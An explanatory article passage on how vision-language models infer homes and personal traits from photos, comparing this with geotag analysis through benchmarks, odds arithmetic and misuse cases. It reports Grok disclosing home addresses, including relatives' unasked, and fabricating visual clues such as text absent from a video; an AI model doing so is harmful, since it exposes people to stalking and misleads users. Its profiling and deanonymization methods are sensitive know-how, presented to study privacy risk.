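If a model misreads a letter in a photo, someone can catch the error by looking at the picture. When the model reads it correctly, the main remaining doubt is whose letter it is. If Hanne's flatmate left an appointment card on the fridge, a model could copy every word correctly and still attribute the flatmate's illness to Hanne.

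Strong links depend on knowledge of the world, and these models have a lot of it. The researchers had needed to look something up for 133 of the labels in the Reddit test, nearly all of them about places. GPT-4V matched about 80% of those 133 without searching, presumably because it had learned which brands, plants or road signs belong where. But this figure uses the generous rule, so most of those matches may be only to the right country. GPT-4V also matched 28 of the 36 labels for education, and the paper gives college logos as an example of a clue to education. But even a strong link can leave a lot of doubt if the trait is rare, as the Packers flag showed.

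There is no sharp line between stereotypes and strong links, since both rest on something being more common among some people than others. With a stereotype, the difference can be tiny. For example, Nordic furniture may be hardly more common in rich homes than in others, so it should barely change an estimate of the owner's income.

The income results fit this. GPT-4V matched 46.3% of the income labels, and the best of the other models matched only 50%. The labels were themselves people's guesses based on the same rooms, so the models could not reliably reproduce a human's stereotype. In the video study, where the true incomes were probably known, qwen-vl-max was right 18% of the time when it answered. Always choosing the most common of the six income bands would be right at least 17% of the time, and probably more. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 58% of its income answers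 right when given sampled frames instead of the full video, but answered only 29% of the questions.

The true accuracy of guessing someone's sex from their room is probably well below GPT-4V's 94.5%, although it may still be a lot better than chance. Of the 128 labels for sex, 108 come from images without any visible part of a person. GPT-4V made only seven errors in total, so it must have matched at least 101 of those 108. It can only have been judging by stereotypes about things like décor and belongings, but the researchers judged by the same things when they made the labels. If a man owns a pink bedspread and never mentions his sex in his comments, the label and the model could both be wrong and the test would count a match. In the video study, qwen-vl-max was right about gender only 79% of the time when it answered, even though a person appeared in about four fifths of the videos.

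A model's explanation can make a stereotype sound like evidence. In one case from the video study, the model inferred that a creator was a woman partly because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water, which it described as a more feminine style. It also inferred that she was single because no companion or relative appeared. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of a model reasoning from behaviour over time, but a married man could have filmed the same walk.

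The researchers also tested whether the clues that models cite actually affect their inferences. They asked a model which object had supported its inference, blurred every object of that kind in the video, and asked for the inference again. For gender, the objects the models named tended to affect the answer. For other facts the connection was weak, and common objects such as phones made the models less accurate even when the models cited them as important. A reader could not tell this from the models' explanations.

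Other studies have isolated the stereotypes. *StylisticBias* (2026) varied features of people's appearance independently of their faces and measured how models' judgements changed. Among demographic features, body type and age had the largest effect, and the models judged people who looked obese or elderly to be less warm and less competent. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini models refused more than 90% of requests to compare people's sexual orientation from photos, yet often complied when asked to edit a photo so that the person looked "gay" or "straight". The models have evidently learned a stereotype of what gay people look like. Someone who believed that stereotype could act on it, even though the edits are no evidence that the models can tell who is gay.

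### What people make of it

Users seem to judge fairly well which inferences are reliable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, interviewed 17 people in China, most of them students, about what AI models could infer from their videos and photos. Fourteen mentioned location and 13 mentioned age or gender, while only seven mentioned income. Eleven said or implied that inferences about traits such as income, education and occupation were less dependable. One thought income was too abstract to infer unless a payslip appeared in the video. With a payslip, a model would be reading the income rather than guessing it. But another participant expected a model to work out a family's income from its Nordic furniture.

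Several interview participants had tried using models to infer facts from photos. One was "dumbfounded" when a model named their street from a photo of a pigeon. For another, a model got the province right but the city wrong, and a model described a third as an engineer. A fourth said they sent a photo of themselves and got back their name and the place where it was taken. The interviews can't show how the model got that name and location. The location might have come from EXIF metadata and the name from the user's account, with no inference from the picture.

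Eight of the 17 participants feared that someone could use a model to identify them, and some connected this with harassment or stalking. Participants also worried about wrong inferences. One imagined filming a video at a temple while travelling and having a model record them as a local who followed that religion. The false profile might then shape what they saw online and what other people thought of them. Such a mistake is much harder to foresee than a model identifying a street from a sign in the video.

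Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of worry exist but not how common they are. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Mickens, 2026) reports a larger study of Priva-See, a system designed to imitate how an advertising company might use a language model to profile phone users. In the study, 465 people ran Priva-See on their own phones and saw what it inferred about them. It made invasive inferences from only part of their data, and the experience significantly changed how willing they were to share such data with apps. If Hanne gives an app access to her photos, its maker could also learn whatever a model can infer from them, and Mickens argues that phones should make this clear before she agrees.

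## How much more do many pictures reveal than one?

An app with access to Hanne's photos may get hundreds of them. How much they reveal together depends on how strong each clue is and whether the clues are independent.

The standard way to combine clues uses odds, so a 1% probability becomes odds of 1 to 99. Each clue has a *likelihood ratio*, which says how many times as common the clue is when a guess is true as when it is false. (For the Packers flag, the ratio was 50.) If the clues are independent,

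$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times LR_3 \times \dots$$

Suppose that 1% of a city's residents live in one district. Three of Hanne's photos show a tram stop, a bakery's paper bag and a playground, and each of these is five times as common in the photos of people who live in the district as in other people's. Then

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = \frac{125}{99}$$

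which is a probability of about 56%. Any one of the clues alone would have given only about 5%.

Suppose Hanne took all three photos on one afternoon while visiting a friend. Anyone who spends an afternoon there is likely to pass the tram stop, the bakery and the playground, so the second and third photos add almost nothing to the first. The three clues then count as one, which makes the odds 5 to 99 and brings the probability back to about 5%. The same photos can therefore justify very different conclusions depending on whether they came from a single visit, which the photos may not show. Dates help a little, since photos from three different months are less likely to come from one visit. But the formula only works if the clues are independent among people who live elsewhere too, and someone who works in the district will photograph its tram stop, bakery and playground all year.

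More photos can also make a guess less likely to be right. If a fourth photo contains something five times as common among people who live elsewhere, its ratio is 1/5 and the 56% falls to 20%. An adversary who looks only for supporting clues will miss this evidence.

Repeated geotags are easier to combine than clues in pictures, because software can count visits to a place without knowing what is there. Clues in pictures are of different kinds, and each has to be interpreted before it can be combined with the others. For a paper bag, someone has to decide what it is evidence of, whether it was Hanne's, and how much more common such bags are in the district than elsewhere. Usually nobody has measured how much more common they are, so a model that combines clues relies on rough estimates.

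### Several clues in one picture

Clues can also add up within a single image. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* gives the example of a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device, which together might narrow the patient down to a few people. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* proposes a scale of risk with four levels:

- Level 1 items, such as a recognisable face or a passport number, identify someone on their own.
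- Level 2 items, such as a full name or a diagnosis, can be linked to a person or are sensitive in themselves.
- Level 3 items, such as age, occupation or a hint of location, become revealing in combination.
- Level 4 items, such as belongings or a home interior, are usually harmless.

An image's score depends on how many items of each level it contains, but one item from a higher level always outweighs any number from lower levels. This is a strange rule for a framework about combinations, because in the odds formula three clues with a ratio of 5 multiply to 125, which is stronger than one clue with a ratio of 100. Postcode, date of birth and gender can together identify one person, but all three are Level 3 items, so they would score below a full name that thousands of people share.

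The researchers asked eight models to score the privacy risk of 6,736 images. Without guidance, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored images 0.17 too low on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and put only 40% of them in the correct one of four risk levels. Some of that error probably arose because the model used a different scale. When the researchers gave it the four levels, the average error almost vanished and it put 70% of images in the correct level, but it still often rated Level 3 images as harmless.

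The ground truth is weakest at Level 3. Two models, one of them Gemini 3 Flash itself, supplied the labels, and in a small check, model and human labels matched on fewer than 60% of Level 3 items. Still, models plausibly detect a passport more readily than a set of weak clues, and people may well do the same.

### Ten photos of one person

A more direct test is to give a model more photos of the same person and see whether it infers more about them. For this purpose, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, built a dataset called PAPI, with ten photos from each of 251 volunteers in 31 occupations. The volunteers also supplied the true answers for 12 attributes, including age, region, income, daily routines, personality type and "leadership tendency".

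The researchers varied the number of photos for 50 volunteers and used a single prompt to ask models to infer everything. The last column of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Photos | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude, if each fact showed in only one photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 51.2% | 62.2% (fitted) |
| 7 | 72.5% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| 9 | 76.2% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| 10 | 79.7% | 75.9% | 79.7% (fitted) |
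| 11 | 80.1% | 76.2% | |

Going from five photos to ten raised Claude's score by 17.5 points. Ten photos are more likely than five to include one that gives the fact away by itself, which is a simpler explanation for the gain than the model combining weak clues.

The last column shows the scores we would expect if that were the full explanation. It assumes that each fact shows in just one of a person's ten photos, so five photos chosen at random have a 50% chance of including it. When the revealing photo is missing, the model guesses and scores 44.7% on average, a value chosen to make the calculation match the actual scores at five and ten photos. The calculation then predicts 69.2% for seven photos and 76.2% for nine, close to the actual 72.5% and 76.2%. The models could therefore have produced nearly the same results without combining clues, though this doesn't prove that they never did.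 Liu and colleagues also attribute the low scores with few photos to missing information.

The levelling off after ten photos is hard to interpret. For all four models in this test, the ten-photo score is identical to the model's average over all 251 people. That would be very unlikely if the score came from a sample of 50, so the ten-photo scores probably come from the full dataset and the others from the sample.

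HolmesEye, the researchers' full system, is designed to combine information from multiple photos. One model describes each photo and then compares photos in small groups. Another drafts a profile, requests missing information and produces the final answers. With Claude in both roles, the system scored 90.5%, almost 11 percentage points above the single prompt.

The researchers also removed each part of the system in turn. Without the comparison of photos, the score fell to 84.9%, but removing any other part lowered it nearly as much. The comparison mattered most for occupation, where the score dropped from 94.3% to 79.6%. That makes sense, because a photo of a whiteboard could come from a teacher, an engineer or a student, and a second photo could show which. Comparing photos did little to help locate people, at least in this dataset, where the score for the region where someone lives only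 dropped from 96.3% to 95.0%.

The system worked best when it compared three photos at a time. Claude was less accurate with groups of five or seven, though newer models may handle larger groups better.

### How far to trust the 90.5%

Fifty educated people did the same task with access to search engines and scored 75.5%. They took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took under three and a half. HolmesEye's scores match its averages over the full dataset, so it was probably not tested on the same 50 profiles as the people were.

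The bigger problem is that the researchers asked volunteers to choose ten photos that subtly reflected their attributes, then checked that the photos and the answers were consistent. Some volunteers replaced their own photos with similar public images. A nurse might, for example, pick a public photo of a hospital corridor as a deliberate clue to her job. Hanne's last ten photos might show only her breakfasts and the cat, with no such clue.

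The income scores suggest this matters a lot. HolmesEye scored 93.6% on income, while the models tested on Reddit images and everyday videos mostly did badly on it. Combining ten photos could explain some of that gap, but combining them would not help if none contained a clue to income.

Partial credit also explains some of it. For attributes with a scale, such as income, an answer close to the truth still earned points. If a scale has five levels and an answer loses a quarter of the credit for each level it is off, someone who always answers "middle" would score at least 50% without looking at a photo. The 90.5% is therefore not the share of facts that the system got right.

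For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded how similar each answer was to the truth. It was also the best-scoring model, and it may have graded answers worded like its own more leniently.

### Linking pictures to the same person

PAPI groups its photos by person, with ten for each. An adversary may first have to work out which pictures relate to the same person, for example when someone has two accounts or appears in a friend's photos. Sun and colleagues tested this with MultiPriv, for which they invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each. Some tasks involve deciding whether two images concern the same person. Others require several steps, such as linking a face to a place and then that place to a name.

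Many of the more than 50 models tested did well. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 87%, and another version about an eighth of its size did equally well. GPT-5 scored only 46%, mainly because it declined nearly half of the tasks. It was right on 91% of the tasks it answered, though these may have been easier than the ones it declined.

These scores show that models can follow links that the researchers planted. The invented people have faces, names and fingerprints that tie their images together, and every puzzle has an answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is noisier and often incomplete. A strong identifier also makes images easy to link, since one name that appears in two of them can be more informative than a dozen weak clues such as paper bags.

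Another group, at Linköping University in Sweden, studied what an adversary could do with the links. *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield* (Liu, Le and Carlsson, 2025) defines a *privacy chain* as a structured story assembled from a model's answers about many separate images. A vision-language model answers questions about each picture, and software stores the answers. A language model then arranges them into an account of what someone wore, whom they met and where they went. The researchers tried this with six open models on about 11,000 photos of 100 celebrities, 1,500 photos of cars and 1,451 of tattoos.

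The celebrities are the least worrying case for ordinary people, because a model can recognise a famous face from its training data but would not recognise Hanne's that way. A licence plate or an unusual tattoo is a better test of the danger, because it can link photos of an unknown person across several accounts.

A chain can also go wrong in ways that a single picture cannot. In the paper's worked example, someone asks what the footballer David Beckham is doing *today*, and the system replies that he is posing with his family. The photos in the celebrity set came from an existing web collection, so the scene may be years old. If Hanne has moved, a system could combine photos of her old and new kitchens and confidently describe a home that never existed.

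### From clues to a name

The clearest measurements of how clues add up come from studies of text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) tested whether language models could tell that two pseudonymous accounts belonged to the same person. The study used 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the main film forum and in at least one smaller film forum. It treated each user's posts in the main forum and in the smaller forums as two separate accounts, and reduced both to film reviews. For each user, the models had to find the matching account among all 9,781.

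The researchers set the method to guess only when it was confident enough for 90% of its guesses to be right. It found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The increase is so steep because, in the odds formula, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a particular account is the right one are 1 to 9,780. If each shared film multiplied the odds by five, one film would bring the probability to only 0.05%, but seven would bring it to about 89%. In practice, the multiplier varies from film to film. People who have seen one superhero film have often seen the next, so the second adds little, while a shared opinion about an obscure film adds much more. People with ten shared films probably also wrote more about each one, which would account for some of the increase.

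The method also works with other kinds of clues. In another test, AI agents with web access received summaries of what 338 users had written on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. But all 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were presumably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

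To test the agents on people who really were pseudonymous, the researchers used published interviews in which scientists discussed their work. The agents appear to have named 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, although nobody could confirm the answers for certain.

Most of these tests also assume that the person being sought is in the data. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens when that is uncertain:

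$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1 - \pi) F}$$

Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and *π* is the share of accounts that have a match to find. *T* is the share of accounts with a match that the method matches correctly, and *M* is the share of them that it matches to the wrong person. *F* is the share of accounts *without* a match for which it names somebody anyway. With invented values of 50% for *T*, 2% for *M* and 3% for *F*, 96% of the guesses are right if every account has a match. If only one account in 100 has a match, the lower base rate reduces that to 14%, even though the method is the same.

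Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one version of their method would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. To do that, it would have to wrongly name someone for at most about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to establish so low a rate.

The researchers tested only writing, not photos. But photos usually come with captions, and a model can describe what a photo shows in text. If Hanne also writes about her half-marathons under her real name, an adversary might link the two accounts and then look up her address in public records, without working out where any of her photos were taken.

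### Has anyone found a home this way?

Several photos of one place seem to help a model locate it more accurately than a single photo. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of three photos taken within 25 metres of each other. GPT-5's average error was 9.3 km, compared with 20.3 km for single photos. The photos in a set can provide partly independent clues, since one might show a street sign and another the hills behind it.

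However, the two averages come from different images, and some of the improvement may be due to the newer model, GPT-5.4, that Wang and colleagues used to combine the evidence from the three photos. An average error of 9.3 km is far too large to locate a home. The test also assumes that the adversary already knows which photos belong together.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Hanne's situation. Its benchmark, SopriBench, contains 50 invented social media users with ten posts each and 1,569 images in total. An AI model wrote a hidden profile for each user, split the private facts into fragments and scattered these over the posts. For example, one post might include a delivery screenshot that shows part of a map, while another mentions a station on the way home. An adversary can infer some of the leaked facts from a single post, but must combine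 several posts to infer 63.4% of them. The researchers planned these leaks, so the percentage does not estimate how often real accounts reveal facts in this way.

Their score gives more credit for specific answers and for sensitive facts. Each answer earns a value *g* between 0 and 1 for how specific it is, with 0 for a wrong answer, and each fact has a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum g \, s}{\sum s}$$

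Suppose a model names the right city for someone's home but nothing more precise (*g* = 0.6, *s* = 5), and gets their sex right (*g* = 1, *s* = 1). It scores (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67.

An agent called Argus, which forms guesses and checks them against other posts, scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best simpler system. Its largest gain, 0.17, was on facts spread over several posts, which is better evidence than the PAPI results that AI models actually combine information. Without the checking step, Argus got more answers at least partly right, but its score fell, so the additional answers must have been vaguer or about less sensitive facts.

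The 0.55 is an average over many kinds of facts, so it does not show how often Argus could find a home. The posts also include captions and the region that the platform displays for each user, so the pictures were not the only evidence. Because AI generated the images, a view from a window probably doesn't match any real street, which removes the kind of clue that Hanne's church tower provides. In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models could build profiles from accumulated phone screenshots with about 70% success, but their users were invented too.

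A search of research papers posted online since 2025 found no study that tries to infer a real person's home from their untagged photos alone. Such a study would need volunteers who share their true addresses and all of their posts, including the uninformative ones, as Tasse, Sciuto and Hong had for geotags. It would also have to count how often the model names the wrong home when it should have given no answer.

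## How do the two threats differ?

A direct comparison with geotags isn't possible without a test on real people's untagged photos, but existing experiments show several differences between the two threats.

| | Home from geotags | Location or traits from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The person can withhold the geotag | The clues are part of the picture, and other people take pictures too |
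| Precision | Often one address, if the person has posted from home | More often a city or district |
| Question | Which of these places is the home? | Where is this? Does this person have the trait? |
| Checking | Someone can check an address | Many traits leave nothing to check |
| Skill and cost | Some programming, almost no money | A typed question, from a few cents |

### Who controls the evidence

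A geotag is provided data, which Hanne can withhold by switching off the coordinates. The location that a model works out from the church tower in her photo is derived data. Hanne provided only the photo, and she may not know that anyone can infer the location from it. Privacy International warns that social media platforms and other companies might make money from locations inferred this way.

People withhold coordinates when they get the choice. Drakonakis and colleagues found that tweets with exact coordinates fell by 94.6% once Twitter users could explicitly choose what to share. Twitter had previously stored coordinates with tweets that displayed only a city name. They calculated that this practice had increased almost 15-fold the number of users whose home or workplace LPAuditor could find. The new setting didn't change old tweets, and anyone who requested the data could still get their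 coordinates.

Hanne can turn off geotagging with one setting, but no equivalent setting removes the clues visible in a photo. Luo and colleagues collected the clues that three models cited when they placed photos of homes in the right metropolitan area, and sorted them into 102 categories. The most common included architecture, plants, lighting, street signs, licence plates and rubbish bins. Hanne can't realistically check every photo for so many kinds of clue.

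Pictures also expose people who never posted anything. Luo and colleagues distinguish *individual risk*, when a photo shows an identifiable person in any location, from *household risk*, when it reveals a private home, whether or not anyone is in view. Household risk affects everyone who lives there. The geotag on a photo from Hanne's kitchen reveals her flatmate's address too, but the picture itself may also show the flatmate's medicine on the counter.

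A party host has even less control. If a guest posts a photo of the living room, it may show the host's family pictures and letters, and nothing the host does on their own phone can prevent that. The same is true of a neighbour whose car is in the background.

### Why 92% and 20% are not comparable

LPAuditor picked the right home for about 92% of users, while the best model in DoxBench placed about 20% of photos within 1,850 feet. Because the first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of photos, they don't show that geotags are more than four times as revealing.

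The 92% is a share of people, while the 20% is a share of photos. Each person had at least ten geotagged posts, some of them from home, and the software could use them all to produce one answer. The model had to locate each photo separately, and someone might have taken it on a street they visited only once.

To see how much this matters, suppose that Hanne posts ten photos and a model has a 20% chance of placing each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it places at least one is

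$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

which is close to LPAuditor's figure. But this comparison is too generous to the model. Ten photos of the same plain kitchen will probably all fail for the same reason. More attempts may not help much either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could name three places for each DoxBench photo instead of one, its success rate rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%. And even if one of the ten guesses is right, the adversary has no easy way to tell which, and the photo it places may show a café.

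The two studies also define a correct answer differently. LPAuditor had to choose the right cluster of posts, which it ties to one postal address, whereas a guess in DoxBench counted as correct if it fell anywhere within a circle of about one square kilometre.

Inference from pictures could affect far more people, however. The 92% applies only to people who geotag, and people post far more pictures than geotags. Tömekçe and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.8 billion image uploads a day in 2014. Suppose that 2% of a platform's million users have geotagged posts from home. LPAuditor would find about 18,400 of their homes. A method that works on pictures would find as many if it succeeded for 1.84% of all users, so it can expose more people even if it is much less accurate. Nobody knows whether current models reach even 1.84% for homes.

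### Choosing a home or detecting a trait

Almost everyone lives somewhere, so a program that looks for Hanne's home can assume there is one and only has to rank the places she has posted from. The starting odds can still be poor. In the 2014 Flickr study, a random guess among a user's squares would have been right only about 2% of the time. But the program can compare the squares, so several can look a bit like a home as long as the real one looks most like it. The program also names only one home, so it makes at most one mistake per person.

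Hanne may not have a given trait, such as an illness, and most people don't. Suppose that 2% of people have a certain illness and a model examines the photos of 10,000 people. It flags 90% of those who have the illness (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*).

- Of the 200 people with the illness, the model flags 180.
- Of the 9,800 people without it, the model wrongly flags 980.

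The share of flagged people who have the illness is

$$\frac{180}{180 + 980} \approx 15.5\%$$

The model classifies 90% of the 10,000 people correctly, but more than five in six of the people it flags are healthy. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that labeled everyone healthy would be correct for 98% of the 10,000.

Improving the sensitivity barely helps. Even if the model caught all 200 people with the illness, only 17% of its flags would be right, because the false alarms come from the other 9,800 people. With sensitivity still at 90%, specificity would have to reach about 98.2% for half of the flags to be right, and about 99.8% for nine in ten. The Reddit image test can't show whether GPT-4V comes close to either figure, because every question had an answer a person could infer.

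This base-rate problem doesn't affect all traits. Everyone has an age, so a model that estimates age is choosing among possible answers, much as it would when locating someone's home. The problem is worst for uncommon traits, including several that people particularly want to keep private, such as a serious illness or membership of a small religious group.

An adversary who already has reason to suspect the people they examine also gets much more reliable answers than one who scans the general public. Suppose the 10,000 people all belong to a patients' forum where 20% have the illness. The same model then flags 1,800 people correctly and 800 wrongly, so 69% of its flags are right.

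Finding a home can also mean searching a long list of candidates. Raven, the tool in Cox's report, compares an interior with many listed homes, and the right one may not be among them.

### When the answer is wrong

An adversary can often check an address against a property register, street-level photos or the name on the doorbell. That makes a wrong address easier to discover than a wrong diagnosis, but it may not protect whoever lives there, because a stalker might check by going to the door.

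Many traits, unlike a home address, can't be checked in a register or by knocking on a door. Suppose a landlord uses software that looks through applicants' public photos. In a photo of Hanne's kitchen, it finds an appointment card from an addiction clinic. The card belongs to her flatmate, but the software reports that Hanne is probably in treatment. The landlord picks another tenant. Hanne is told only that the flat is taken, so she can't correct the mistake. The landlord won't discover it either, because Hanne never gets the chance to move in and pay her rent on time.

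The software's report would probably sound reasonable. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give good reasons for their answers. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, wrote down how they located 500 Street View scenes, and the researchers compared their reasons with those of nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2% of the scenes, slightly better than one expert (90.0%) and worse than the other two (about 97%).

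The models' explanations were much weaker. On a scale where 100 means the reasons fully match an expert's, experts averaged 57 against each other, and GPT-4.1, the best model, scored 44. The researchers also gave a language model the country and city without the picture and asked it to make up reasons, which scored 18. Four small open models that were given the picture scored between 22 and 29, not much better than the made-up reasons.

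GPT-4.1 named the right country for only 77.8% of the scenes, the lowest share of the five proprietary models, even though its explanations scored highest. The five models' explanation scores were close, and the automatic scoring differed from human graders by about 12 points on a typical explanation, so the ranking of explanations is uncertain. Still, the result gives no reason to trust an answer just because its explanation is good.

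James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that a model first recognises a place and then goes "hunting for evidence to support that" (Georgia Tech, 2026). He says some of the evidence is real and some is fabricated.

A fabricated clue can be very specific. When users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran in different replies, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Grok also claimed that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport". The only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic, so anyone who couldn't read Arabic might have believed the claim.

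Letting a model look further doesn't always correct a mistake. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested models that could turn and move through a scene before they guessed. In the rounds that ended with the right city, their guesses got steadily closer. In other rounds, the models struggled to abandon a wrong first idea even when they saw evidence against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that models that got a photo's location wrong often went on to get its date and photographer wrong too. Similarly, a model that puts Hanne in the wrong district could misjudge her income if it uses the district to estimate it.

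Wrong answers can also put strangers in danger. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré reports giving Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Ten answers contained the person's current home address and seven contained an old one. In a dozen other cases, Grok gave addresses and other details for somebody else, often several people with similar names. A stalker who acted on the wrong or outdated answers could have ended up at the home of a namesake or of someone who had moved in later. Grok also frequently gave the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. Because the test started from names, it doesn't measure how often a model misreads a photo, but a wrong address is just as dangerous to the people living there whether the model produced it from a name or a photo.

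### Skill and cost

People located photos from their contents long before AI models could. Talreja and colleagues recall the explorer Frederick Cook, who claimed in 1906 to have made the first ascent of Denali and offered as evidence a summit photograph that turned out to show a different mountain. Radu Casapu, the GeoGuessr champion, told Georgia Tech how he placed a road in north-western Spain. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which suggested northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia, and the signposts were flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but not in Portugal.

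A skilled investigator could always have studied Hanne's kitchen window, but few people have that skill, so models still add to the threat. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* points out that investigators may need years to learn to locate photos this way, while GeoSpy, the earlier version of Raven, let almost anyone do it.

Cost has fallen too. Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours, which they valued at $1,400, labelling their Reddit images. GPT-4V answered the same questions in five minutes for $12, or about two cents per label compared with $2.53 for the humans. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers also had to work out which facts each image revealed, while the model received only the questions that had answers.

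Those are 2024 prices, and a search found no later repeat of the comparison. Prices from 2026 are available for other tasks. Shi and colleagues paid less than 20 cents per photo for geolocation, and the AI agents that Thees and colleagues tested on location tracks cost $2.24 per person. Both are well above two cents, but these systems search the web and take many steps, whereas GPT-4V answered a question about an image.

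Saving $2.51 makes no difference to a stalker with one target. But if a company wants to know one fact about each of 100,000 people, human labellers would cost about $253,000 at the 2024 rates and need over 7,000 hours, while the model would cost about $2,200 and need 15 hours. The low price matters most for mass profiling, which is also where a rare trait produces the most false alarms. For stalking, the bigger change is that it no longer takes much skill.

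Inference from geotags was already cheap. LPAuditor ran entirely on public data and free services, although somebody had to program it.

### Who can refuse

By changing its app, Twitter could stop nearly all users from sharing new coordinates, but no single company has that kind of control over what models infer from pictures.

A *hosted* model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a request or keep a log of it for the police. But an adversary can choose the most permissive provider. In Dupré's test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined simple requests for addresses, while Grok flatly refused only one.

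An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no provider can refuse or log requests. These models are usually less accurate than proprietary ones. In the Reddit test, the best open model matched 66.4% of the labels, compared with 77.6% for GPT-4V. The gap was wider in *GeoRC*, where the small open models named the right country for 58% to 69% of scenes and the proprietary models for 78% to 91%.

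Larger or more specialised open models may do much better. According to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities have built GeoVista, an open system that aims to match Gemini 2.5 Flash. It zooms in on details and searches the web, so a search company might still see some of its queries.

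### Good uses

Investigators and journalists have good reasons to work out where photos were taken, and restricting models would affect them too. According to an internal Miami-Dade police email quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*, early testing of GeoSpy "shows promise for developing investigative leads". This is encouraging, but it is not a measured result.

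Journalists have published more detailed tests. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network republished from Bellingcat, describes a 2025 trial on the investigators' own holiday photos. One photo showed a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Google's AI Mode correctly identified Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Many older models chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel is on a pier, and GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France.

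Scheveningen would still have been a useful lead for an investigator, who could have looked up pictures of the pier, seen that it didn't match and tried other Dutch resorts. Bellingcat warns users not to rely solely on the models' answers, since even the best sometimes "confidently point to the wrong location". The models' advantage over existing tools was also recent, since the image search tool Google Lens had beaten most of them in Bellingcat's first trial two months earlier.

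### Documented misuse

There is little evidence that individuals have used vision-language models to find someone's home. The clearest case involves the media personality Dave Portnoy, who posted a photo of his vandalised front lawn in November 2025, with no address in it. A user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where it was, and Grok publicly replied with what it said was Portnoy's home address. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that the reply had over 1.3 million views and that the address seemed to match the yard on Street View.

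The person who asked may have meant no harm, and it is worrying that a casual question was enough to publish an address. But the case is weak evidence of image geolocation, because Grok may have looked up where Portnoy lived. The photo came from his own account, and the press had already covered his purchase of the house.

Other evidence is less direct. 404 Media reports that some GeoSpy users asked for help with stalking women, but not that any of them succeeded, and the company's founder pushed back against such requests. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes Grok's disclosures as actual harm rather than a risk, but the harm it records is the disclosure itself. A stalker did real harm after locating a Japanese singer from a reflection in her eyes, but that was in 2019, before these models existed.

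Recent stalking cases don't fill the gap. *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met* (Komando, 2026) describes two American men whom police arrested that August on suspicion of targeting women they had seen on social media. Police say one of the men "researched them and found their address", but the column doesn't explain how and mentions no AI model. The column's sponsor also sells address removal, so Komando has a reason to stress the danger.

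The shortage of cases doesn't prove that misuse is rare. A victim may never learn how a stalker found her, and if police write only "researched" in their report, he could have used anything from a phone directory to a vision-language model.

Many stalkers can also get a home address more easily by buying it. Sherman (2026) notes in *Dear Chatbots* that abusers have long bought addresses from people-search companies for a few dollars or less, and Komando found files for as little as $0.95. But those companies usually need a name to search for, so inference from photos would be most useful against somebody like Hanne, who posts under a nickname. None of the documented cases clearly involves such a person.

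## Which protections work once the geotag is gone?

The surest way to prevent someone from inferring a home location from geotags is to publish no coordinates. A platform can strip EXIF metadata from uploaded pictures, offer place tags such as a city instead of exact points, or leave location off until the user switches it on. If Hanne's posts carry no coordinates, software like LPAuditor has nothing to group into clusters.

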